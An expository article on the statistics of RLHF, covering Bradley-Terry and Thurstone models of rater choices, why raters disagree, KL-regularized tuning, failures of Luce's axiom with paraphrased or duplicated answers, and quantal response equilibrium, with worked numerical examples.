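# Bounded rationality models of human raters and KL-regularized alignment objectives

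## How are people's comparisons used to train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows people, called raters, pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which answer each rater prefers. The developer then fits a scoring function to those choices and adjusts the model to give high-scoring answers more often. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a set of probabilities over the possible answers to a prompt.

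Developers turned to comparisons because many of the qualities they want can't be checked against a correct answer. No test can establish which of two poems is better or which explanation is kinder. Judging an answer is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on tuning language models.

### From two answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset entry contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but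 not whether the rater made that choice because of the name, the caveat or the fuller reply.

Developers usually train the model twice before raters see its answers. They first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The resulting model produces candidate answers for raters to compare. Some interfaces let raters choose a tie, while Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the result to a winner and a loser before training on it.

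The next step turns winners and losers into numbers. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that gives a score. The link between scores and choices comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

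$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A reward gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and larger gaps approach 100% without reaching it. Only the gap matters: adding 100 to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged.

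Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. Those ten choices are most probable when the formula gives A a 70% chance of being chosen, which requires a reward gap equal to the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. A real reward model is fitted on the same principle, but it will not match every split exactly, because it must fit thousands of prompts with one set of parameters and usually has only a few choices for each pair.

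### From a score to a tuned model

The developer now tunes the policy to earn more reward. Pushing reward as high as possible tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate, and tuning can find answers that score well through its errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a starting model, the reference policy, which is typically the model trained on demonstrations:

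$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy being tuned, y is an answer drawn from it, and the outer average is taken over prompts. τ is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average, over many answers drawn from the tuned policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each 50%, and the tuned policy gives A 70% and B 30%. The log ratio is 0.34 for A and −0.51 for B, and weighting these by 70% and 30% gives a divergence of about 0.08. At 90/10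 the divergence is 0.37, and for a policy that always answers A it is 0.69. The divergence is zero only if the two policies match, and it is infinite if the tuned policy gives any probability to an answer the reference policy never produces.

With the reward gap of 0.85 from the ten raters, moving the policy from 70% A to 90% A raises average reward by 0.17 and the divergence by 0.29. If τ is 1, the penalty grows by more than the reward, so the move makes the policy worse overall. If τ is 0.1, the penalty grows by only 0.03, and the move is an improvement. An exact formula gives the best policy for a given τ by reweighting the reference policy's probabilities according to reward.

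Not all tuning uses this objective anymore. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert describes how the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted the coefficient during training to keep the divergence near a target, and how practitioners later moved to a small fixed coefficient or none. The published recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have no KL penalty to a reference policy. Lambert connects the change to long tasks in which the model uses tools, and to rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model. The penalty remains central to the theory of tuning on human preferences. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

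Other methods do not rely on a single reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, start from the probability that a rater prefers one policy's answer to another's. That probability can also serve as the payoff in a game between two players who each supply an answer. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. The strategies may be random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time.

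### Why raters split

Two raters who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) collects figures from early RLHF projects. In OpenAI's work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Paid raters in the InstructGPT project also agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after screening that favoured raters who agreed with the researchers. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean that raters split roughly 84 to 16 on each one, but real datasets mix easy pairs with pairs that divide people almost evenly.

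One source of the variation is that people choose with limited time, attention and skill, which is called bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits the term to Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s to replace the all-knowing, perfectly calculating agent of economics with one that has only the information and computing power of a real organism. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated what the older standard demands with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. A rater with two minutes to compare two long answers about tax law faces a similar problem.

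The usual mathematical treatment assigns a probability to each choice instead of assuming that a person always picks the better option. This captures only part of Simon's idea. Simon wanted to know how people reach decisions, including what shortcuts they use and how their surroundings matter, whereas a choice probability shows only how often they choose each option. It also doesn't explain why the choices vary. A 70/30 split can arise in at least three ways, which call for different responses.

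The first is slips. All ten raters would prefer A if they read both answers carefully, but three misread or lost concentration. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of an annotator who judges twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and answers true once and false once. Slips show up when the same person repeats a comparison. A rater who slips 30% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice in only 58% of cases. Such inconsistency is common. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

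When raters really disagree, each makes the same choice every time the comparison is repeated. Seven raters might always prefer A and three always prefer B, because they want different things from an answer. In another illustration by Chew and colleagues, one annotator always marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive and another never does, and neither is mistaken by their own standard.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a lot of apparent disagreement of this kind in two datasets of roughly 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons, each judged by several people. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite sides and at least some felt more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs diverged in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to matters such as length,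 format or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of cases. The researchers did not ask the raters for their reasons or repeat the comparisons, so some of what looks like taste may be inattention.

The third possibility is a shared bias, which moves many raters in the same direction, away from the judgment they would reach with better information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding by Hosking and colleagues that raters tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. They also describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot learned behaviour that looked right only from the camera angle available to the raters. If seven of ten raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, repeating the question or asking a thousand more people may well produce the same mistaken majority.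 Exposing the error requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as an expert's judgment or a fact-check.

In practice, raters' errors can be hard to distinguish from real differences of opinion. Length can be a matter of taste, since some people want more detail than others, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists it as a source of error, because longer answers look more helpful than they are. Lack of knowledge can look like disagreement too. An annotator with no medical training might reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, and no test of consistency would reveal the mistake.

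Raters sometimes have no preference between two answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) considers a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. The rater may have a weak but real preference, in which case training on it is defensible. The same rate could also come from a rater with no view at all, or from choices that depend on the wording of the question or the order of the answers. A rater with no view and no such influence would choose A about half the time, so a lopsided split among people without opinions points to bias.

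Inconsistency can also distort the combined ratings. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would be more likely to narrow a majority than to reverse it. But removing annotators also changes whose opinions are counted, and the inconsistent ones may have held different views.

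How much of the variation counts as error, and where that error lies, depends on the standard. Chew and colleagues studied a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs, then reviewed their own and each other's labels two months later. Measured against the consensus label, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). Measured against each annotator's own later verdict, they varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four annotators are too few to say much about people in general, and judging inference is a different task from choosing a preferred answer.

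The reward model receives none of this information. A vote of seven to three produces a reward gap of 0.85 whether three people made a mistake, three people wanted something else, or seven people were swayed by a confident tone. If the three made a mistake, the gap reflects how reliably raters spot the better answer. If they wanted something else, it reflects the size of the majority, which may not measure how much better anyone finds A. If the seven shared a bias towards confident answers, the gap measures their error, and tuning then pushes the language model towards that error.

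### Where noise enters

Noise enters this process at two points. The first is the rater's choice. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference in value by a number b, the rater's precision:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(b\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]\big)$$

Here r is the true value of an answer to the rater, which the reward model is trained to estimate. When b is zero, the rater chooses each answer half the time. If A is better by 1 unit, a rater with b = 0.85 chooses it 70% of the time, and one with b = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. The coefficient b describes random mistakes. Real disagreement has to be represented by using a different r for different raters, and a bias that raters share is an error in r, so changing b can't remove it.

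A language model also chooses randomly, drawing its answer from the probabilities its policy assigns, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A small KL coefficient τ lets tuning concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answers, while a large τ keeps the probabilities close to those of the reference policy, which may itself put nearly all its probability on one answer or spread it over many. Papers often write β for both τ and the rater's coefficient b, although a higher b ties the rater's choices more tightly to value, while a higher τ ties the model's choices less tightly to reward.

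## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about raters?

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve to turn a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. Many other S-shaped curves also run from 0 to 1, so this choice needs a justification. One comes from random utility models, in which a person picks the option whose value plus a random term is highest. The distribution assumed for the random term determines the shape of the curve.

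### From random value to the logistic curve

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, whose true values to the rater are $r_A$ and $r_B$. The rater perceives each value with some noise ε,

$$u_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad u_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

and chooses A if $u_A$ is larger than $u_B$. Writing d for $r_A - r_B$, this happens when $\varepsilon_B$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_A + d$.

Now assume that the two noise terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. A draw falls below t with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$, and the density at t is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. If the noise on A happens to equal t, the rater chooses A with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of t, and substituting $s = e^{-t}$, gives

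$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})}\,dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-d})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing the noise by b changes the result to σ(bd), so rater precision is the inverse of the size of the noise. In this notation, the variance given in lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Binary Choice* is π²/6b². The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about 1.28 reward units when b is 1, and 0.43 when b is 3.

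The derivation doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute it to differences between annotators. Each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each answer and always makes the same choice, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the comparison. The same formula also describes a single rater whose perception changes from one occasion to the next. If that rater compares three equally good answers in pairs, there is a one in four chance that they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. An annotator with fixed biases never produces such a cycle. A dataset with one choice per comparison can't distinguish these cases, so a good Bradley-Terry fit is not evidence that raters' choices differ because of mistakes rather than disagreement.

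### What the votes leave undetermined

The model's predictions depend only on the reward gap between answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't change them. An answer with a reward of 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another. The constants also don't change the best policy under the standard tuning objective, because the best policy for a prompt depends only on how the answers to that prompt compare with each other.

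The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. If A beats B 70% of the time, the raters' precision, b, multiplied by the reward gap must be 0.85, so the gap could be 1 with a precision of 0.85, or 0.5 with a precision of 1.7. Developers usually set b to 1, which makes the fitted reward equal to the true value multiplied by the raters' precision. More votes of the same kind can't separate the two. If several raters share the same values, their relative precision can be estimated from their votes, because a rater who is twice as precise has log odds twice as large on every pair, but the overall scale can only be determined with other evidence.

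When raters have different values, the fitted gap may be far from their average. Suppose two raters supply equal numbers of votes and together choose A 70% of the time. Both might have a gap of 0.85, or one might have a gap of 20 and practically always choose A, while the other has a gap of −0.41 and chooses A 40% of the time. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases, but the average in the second is 9.8. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that with two such raters and two answers, no method can recover the average reward in every case, even from unlimited votes.

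### Normal, unequal and correlated noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a random utility model of comparisons in 1927, before Bradley and Terry published theirs. The standard form of Thurstone's model uses normally distributed noise, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve Φ. The two curves nearly coincide once they are on the same scale, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The models differ at the extremes, because normal noise makes raters much less likely to choose an option with a far lower score. If raters choose A over B 99.75% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies a score gap of 6, while a normal model that matches it in the middle range implies about 4.8.

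Changing the relationship between the noise terms matters more. With normal noise, the general formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s_{AB}}\right), \qquad s_{AB}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2c_{AB}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two noise terms and $c_{AB}$ is their covariance. Bradley-Terry and the simplest Thurstone model treat $s_{AB}$ as the same for every pair.

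Some answers are harder to judge than others. If A is better than B by 1 unit and the noise in raters' judgments of each answer has a standard deviation of 1, raters choose A 76% of the time. If B is a dense technical answer whose noise has a standard deviation of 3, they choose A only 62% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit underestimates the difference in value. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by giving each answer a distribution of possible scores, which can be wide for an ambiguous answer or have two peaks where raters disagree. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. The method improved accuracy on reward model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier models, but it still draws the two answers' scores independently, so it leaves out any correlation between them.

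A rater's errors on two answers are likely to be correlated when the answers resemble each other. A rater who misjudges one version of an explanation will probably misjudge a lightly edited version in the same way, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. Suppose A is 0.5 units better than its near-copy A′, and the noise in the rater's judgment of each has a standard deviation of 1. Raters would choose A 64% of the time if the noise were independent, and 87% of the time if it had a correlation of 0.9. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these choices would give a gap of 0.57 in the first case and 1.88 in the second, although the difference in value is the same.

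### Two answers, then three

Votes on a single pair can't contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap. The model becomes restrictive when the same answers appear in several comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n answers have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free parameters to fit them. With three answers, two parameters must fit three probabilities, and with ten answers, nine must fit 45.

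The restriction is the cycle condition. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log odds of preferring A to B, that is, the logarithm of P(A ≻ B)/P(B ≻ A). A single reward fits all the probabilities exactly if and only if

$$\ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C) + \ell(C,A) = 0$$

for every three answers A, B and C. In one direction the proof is immediate. If rewards exist, the sum is $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A)$, and everything cancels. For the other direction, pick any answer A as a baseline, give it a reward of 0, and give every other answer X the reward ℓ(X,A). Reversing a comparison flips the sign of its log odds, so the condition implies ℓ(X,Y) = ℓ(X,A) − ℓ(Y,A), which is exactly the difference between the two rewards. Hamilton and colleagues trace this argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, and note that the same condition appears in the theory of Markov chains as Kolmogorov's criterion.

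For example, suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each comparison has odds of 7 to 3, so under the model the odds for A over C must be 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. If raters actually prefer A to C 70% of the time, the log odds around the loop sum to 0.85 instead of zero, and no reward fits exactly. The best Bradley-Terry fit, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, predicts 64%, 64% and 76%. The cycle condition therefore rules out many preferences besides circular ones, including these, where majorities put the answers in the clear order A, B, C.

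Correlated noise breaks the condition too. Suppose an unrelated answer C, exactly as good as A′, is added to the earlier example of A and its near-copy A′. Raters choose A over A′ 87% of the time, split evenly between A′ and C, and choose A over C only 64% of the time. Bradley-Terry would require 87% for A over C as well. These votes also violate a weaker property, strong stochastic transitivity, which Fang and colleagues identify as common to all models based on a difference in value. Under this property, if A usually beats A′, and A′ beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. He and Natenzon (2023) study a looser model in which similar options are easier to compare. Its only testable implication is moderate transitivity, which, roughly, requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller rate. These votes meet that requirement.

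Noise can produce circular majorities. Suppose raters perceive A's quality as 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B's as 1, 6 or 8, and C's as 3, 5 or 7, all independently. Each answer's perceived quality averages 5, yet A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. If the noise can differ between pairs without restriction, a random utility model can fit any votes, so the model constrains the votes only through its restrictions on the noise.

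Disagreement among raters can have the same effect without any noise. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each rater is consistent. How far real votes on AI answers depart from the cycle condition is an empirical question.

### Choosing from a longer menu

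Some interfaces show raters three or more answers and ask for the best one, or for a ranking. Extending Bradley-Terry to these cases requires a further assumption, which the psychologist Duncan Luce stated in 1959. Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. The probability of choosing A from a menu S is then

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{Y \in S} e^{r_Y}}$$

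Independent Gumbel noise on every option gives this same formula. In *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, Breitmoser (2018) derives it without assuming any noise distribution, using the independence of irrelevant alternatives and conditions such as invariance to adding a constant to every value. Applying the formula repeatedly to choose the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on, gives a probability for every ranking. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which is still used for tuning on ranked lists, including in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).

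The independence assumption fails for paraphrases. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, consider a language model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". When raters compare two answers at a time, they split evenly on every pair, since cat lovers don't care which word the model uses. All log odds are zero, so the cycle condition holds and the three answers receive equal rewards. Luce's formula then predicts that each answer will get a third of the choices when raters see all three. But half of the raters would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would divide their votes between "cat" and "feline".

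Correlated noise accounts for the difference. If the three options have equal values and normally distributed noise, "dog" gets 33% of the choices when all the noise is independent, 45% when the noise for "cat" and "feline" has a correlation of 0.9, and 50% when their noise is identical. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore fit pairwise votes perfectly and still make wrong predictions about choices among three or more options.

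### Perverse incentives

Xu and colleagues argue that this failure can make tuning favour the answers that fewer people want. In their example, 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each menu contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority split evenly between the two popular answers, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the third gets 40%. A reward model fitted with Luce's formula scores the minority's answer higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If raters had compared one answer of each kind, the popular one would have led by 0.41.

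The effect on the tuned model depends on τ, the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the popular kind makes up 60% of the tuned policy's output when τ is 1 and 10% when τ is 0.1. In the paper's proofs, the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, so the policy eventually produces only the less popular kind.

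The problem is mild for ordinary pairwise reward models because a pair with both kinds has one answer of each, so neither kind's vote is split. On longer menus, the order reverses when the popular kind's share of the answers exceeds its share of the choices. In the paper's simulations, the starting model produced the popular kind 80% of the time. On menus of four that contained both kinds, popular answers made up about 66% of the answers on average but got only 60% of the choices. The reversal is more likely when the starting model already favours what most people want.

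Xu and colleagues also tried this with real language models. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. They instructed a simulated rater, also GPT-4, to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time whether the menu had one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on the pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. One trained on the menus of four did worse than chance, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The published results cover one prompt and simulated raters, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it matters.

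Other training methods fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to reflect the range of preferences in a population by treating the policy's own log probabilities as rewards. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, training makes each phrasing of the popular answer 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. With 10 phrasings of the popular answer and 100 of the other, the policy gives the popular answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which also works directly on the policy's probabilities. They expect both methods to favour long answers, since a longer message has more equivalent phrasings.

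They suggest converting menu choices into pairwise ones, but the result depends on how this is done. In the three-answer example, counting the chosen answer as a winner over each rejected one still gives the minority's answer four wins for every three by either popular answer. Complete rankings work better because raters in the majority place both popular answers above the third, so splitting the rankings into all their pairs recovers the correct 60/40 vote. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the same rankings also gives the right order, but it puts the popular answers' lead at 0.69 instead of 0.41.

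### Duplicates in pairwise data

Pairwise training is less safe than this suggests when raters disagree, because adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer has the highest average win rate. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and a developer adds C, a copy of B with a typo. The majority ranks the three answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A.

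When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rates. Procaccia and colleagues credit this connection to Siththaranjan and colleagues. In the example, the fit put A ahead of B by 0.41 before the developer added C. With C included, it puts B ahead of A by 0.30, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning can also shift when the added answer is nearly indistinguishable to raters from an existing one. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance earned the highest reward in the original dataset, but art overtook it after the researchers added near-duplicates. Their remedy, which gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, kept the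 rewards roughly stable. They caution that they built the example to show the problem and that it doesn't show how common such duplicates are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats robustness to near-duplicates as a natural first benchmark for Bradley-Terry reward learning.

### Is the right order enough?

A reward model may not need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. If so, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would work. The argument is clearly correct for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Squaring positive rewards, for example, doesn't change which answer has the highest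 one.

Order consistency allows simpler reward models. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether an answer would win its comparison, without showing them the competing answer, and used the classifiers' log odds as the reward. They tested the approach in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, picking the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry models, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models instead of human raters, and their errors followed the logistic curve. The comparison therefore tests how well each method learns from noisy labels only when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

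Best-of-N sampling also has no KL penalty. When there is a KL penalty, the size of the reward gaps determines how far the policy moves. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely under the reference policy, and τ is 1. The table compares the reference policy with the best policies for three reward models that all rank the answers correctly.

| Fitted rewards | Policy's probabilities | Average true reward | KL divergence | True reward minus penalty |
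|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0, 1.7, 2 | 7%, 39%, 53% | 1.46 | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| 0, 1, 8 | under 1%, under 1%, over 99% | 2.00 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

Best-of-N sampling would treat the three reward models identically. Under the KL penalty, they produce different policies, and the last one does worse on the full objective than no tuning. A developer could offset a uniform stretch of the rewards by raising τ, since doubling every gap has the same effect as halving τ, but no single value of τ corrects an uneven distortion. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a general example of such a distortion. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the best policy in the same way as a particular order-preserving transformation of the reward.

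*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all answers correctly, the policy that maximizes its reward under the KL penalty still has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem requires that the answers aren't all equally good and that the reference policy gives each of them some probability. It holds because, with a correct ranking, tuning multiplies the probability of better answers by larger factors. All three tuned policies in the table satisfy the theorem. It doesn't guarantee that the gain is worth the divergence, or that the policy is close to the best one for the true reward.

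Reward gaps also affect training before it reaches an optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) shows that when rewards vary little across the answers a policy produces, the training gradient becomes very small. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but with tiny gaps can therefore leave the policy almost unchanged.

The assumption about noise thus matters more for tuning than for predicting votes. For the pair that raters split 99.75% to 0.25%, both models reproduce the vote exactly, but Bradley-Terry infers a gap of 6 and the normal model a gap of about 4.8. With a τ of 1, tuning on the Bradley-Terry gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 400, while tuning on the normal model's gap multiplies them by about 120.

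## What is quantal response, and how does it differ from random utility?

The random utility models of the previous section describe a person choosing among options whose values don't depend on anyone else's choice. Often, though, the values do depend on other people's choices. For example, a driver picking one of two roads cares how many other drivers pick each. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) models situations of this kind. Each player chooses noisily and takes into account that the others do too.

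A quantal response function turns the expected payoffs of a player's options into choice probabilities. Options with higher expected payoffs are more likely to be chosen, but the best one is not chosen with certainty. The Bradley-Terry formula is a simple example with two options. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a state of a game in which every player responds in this way to the other players' actual choice probabilities.

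### The fixed point

Write $p_i(a)$ for the probability that player i chooses option a, and $u_i(a, p_{-i})$ for the payoff that player i can expect from a when the others choose with probabilities $p_{-i}$. In the most common version, logit QRE, every player's probabilities satisfy

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\,p_{-i})}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u_i(a',\,p_{-i})}}$$

where λ is the precision of the players' choices. This is Luce's formula from the previous section with one change. The payoffs on the right depend on the other players' probabilities, which come from the same formula and depend in turn on $p_i$. A solution is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the formulas return unchanged. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one, because the response functions are continuous.

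When λ is 0, players choose uniformly at random. As λ grows, players increasingly choose the options with the highest expected payoffs. Any limit of the equilibria as λ goes to infinity is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria may not be limits of this kind.

In quantal response equilibrium, players make errors when choosing but correctly predict the probabilities of their opponents' choices. The textbook chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains that "equilibrium" refers to this assumption of correct beliefs. For example, a player may pick the worse option three times in ten, yet know exactly how often everyone else does so.

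### A worked example

Matching pennies is a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the version below, Row gets an unusually large payoff for one of the matches. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Up 50% of the time and Column chooses Left 10% of the time. Up and Down then both give Row 0.9 on average, and Left and Right both give Column 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing.

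The logit QRE at λ = 1 can be found by starting with Column choosing Left half the time. Up then gives Row 4.5 on average and Down gives 0.5, a gap of 4, so Row chooses Up with probability σ(4), or 98%. Left now gives Column 0.02 on average and Right gives 0.98, so Column cuts Left to 28%. That makes Up less attractive, and Row reduces it to 85%. Column then raises Left to 33%, Row raises Up to 91%, and Column lowers Left to 31%. Each swing is about 40% as large as the one before, and the probabilities settle at 89% Up and 31% Left. At those rates Up gives Row 2.82 and Down gives 0.69, and the logistic function turns that gap of 2.13 back into 89%.

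Row's large payoff affects the two equilibria very differently. If it were 1 instead of 9, the game would be symmetric and both players would choose each option half the time, with or without noise. Raising it to 9 leaves Row's Nash probability of Up at 50%, because that probability depends only on Column's payoffs and is the only one that makes Column indifferent between Left and Right. Only Column's behavior changes, with Left falling from 50% to 10% to remove Row's incentive to favor Up.

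A noisy Column doesn't choose Left that rarely. Column gains at most 1 unit by choosing Right, so at λ = 1 it still chooses Left at least about 27% of the time. Up is therefore better for Row however often Row chooses it, and Row chooses it most of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call this the own-payoff effect and note that it appears in laboratory experiments.

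The equilibrium changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Row chooses Up | Column chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| ∞ (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Row chooses Up half the time at both extremes of λ. At λ = 0 Row ignores the payoffs, and in the Nash equilibrium Column's choices make Row's expected payoffs equal. In between, the rate at which Row chooses Up rises to nearly 90% and then falls. A little noise can therefore move a player away from an even split, which would not happen if noise only mixed the Nash prediction with random choice.

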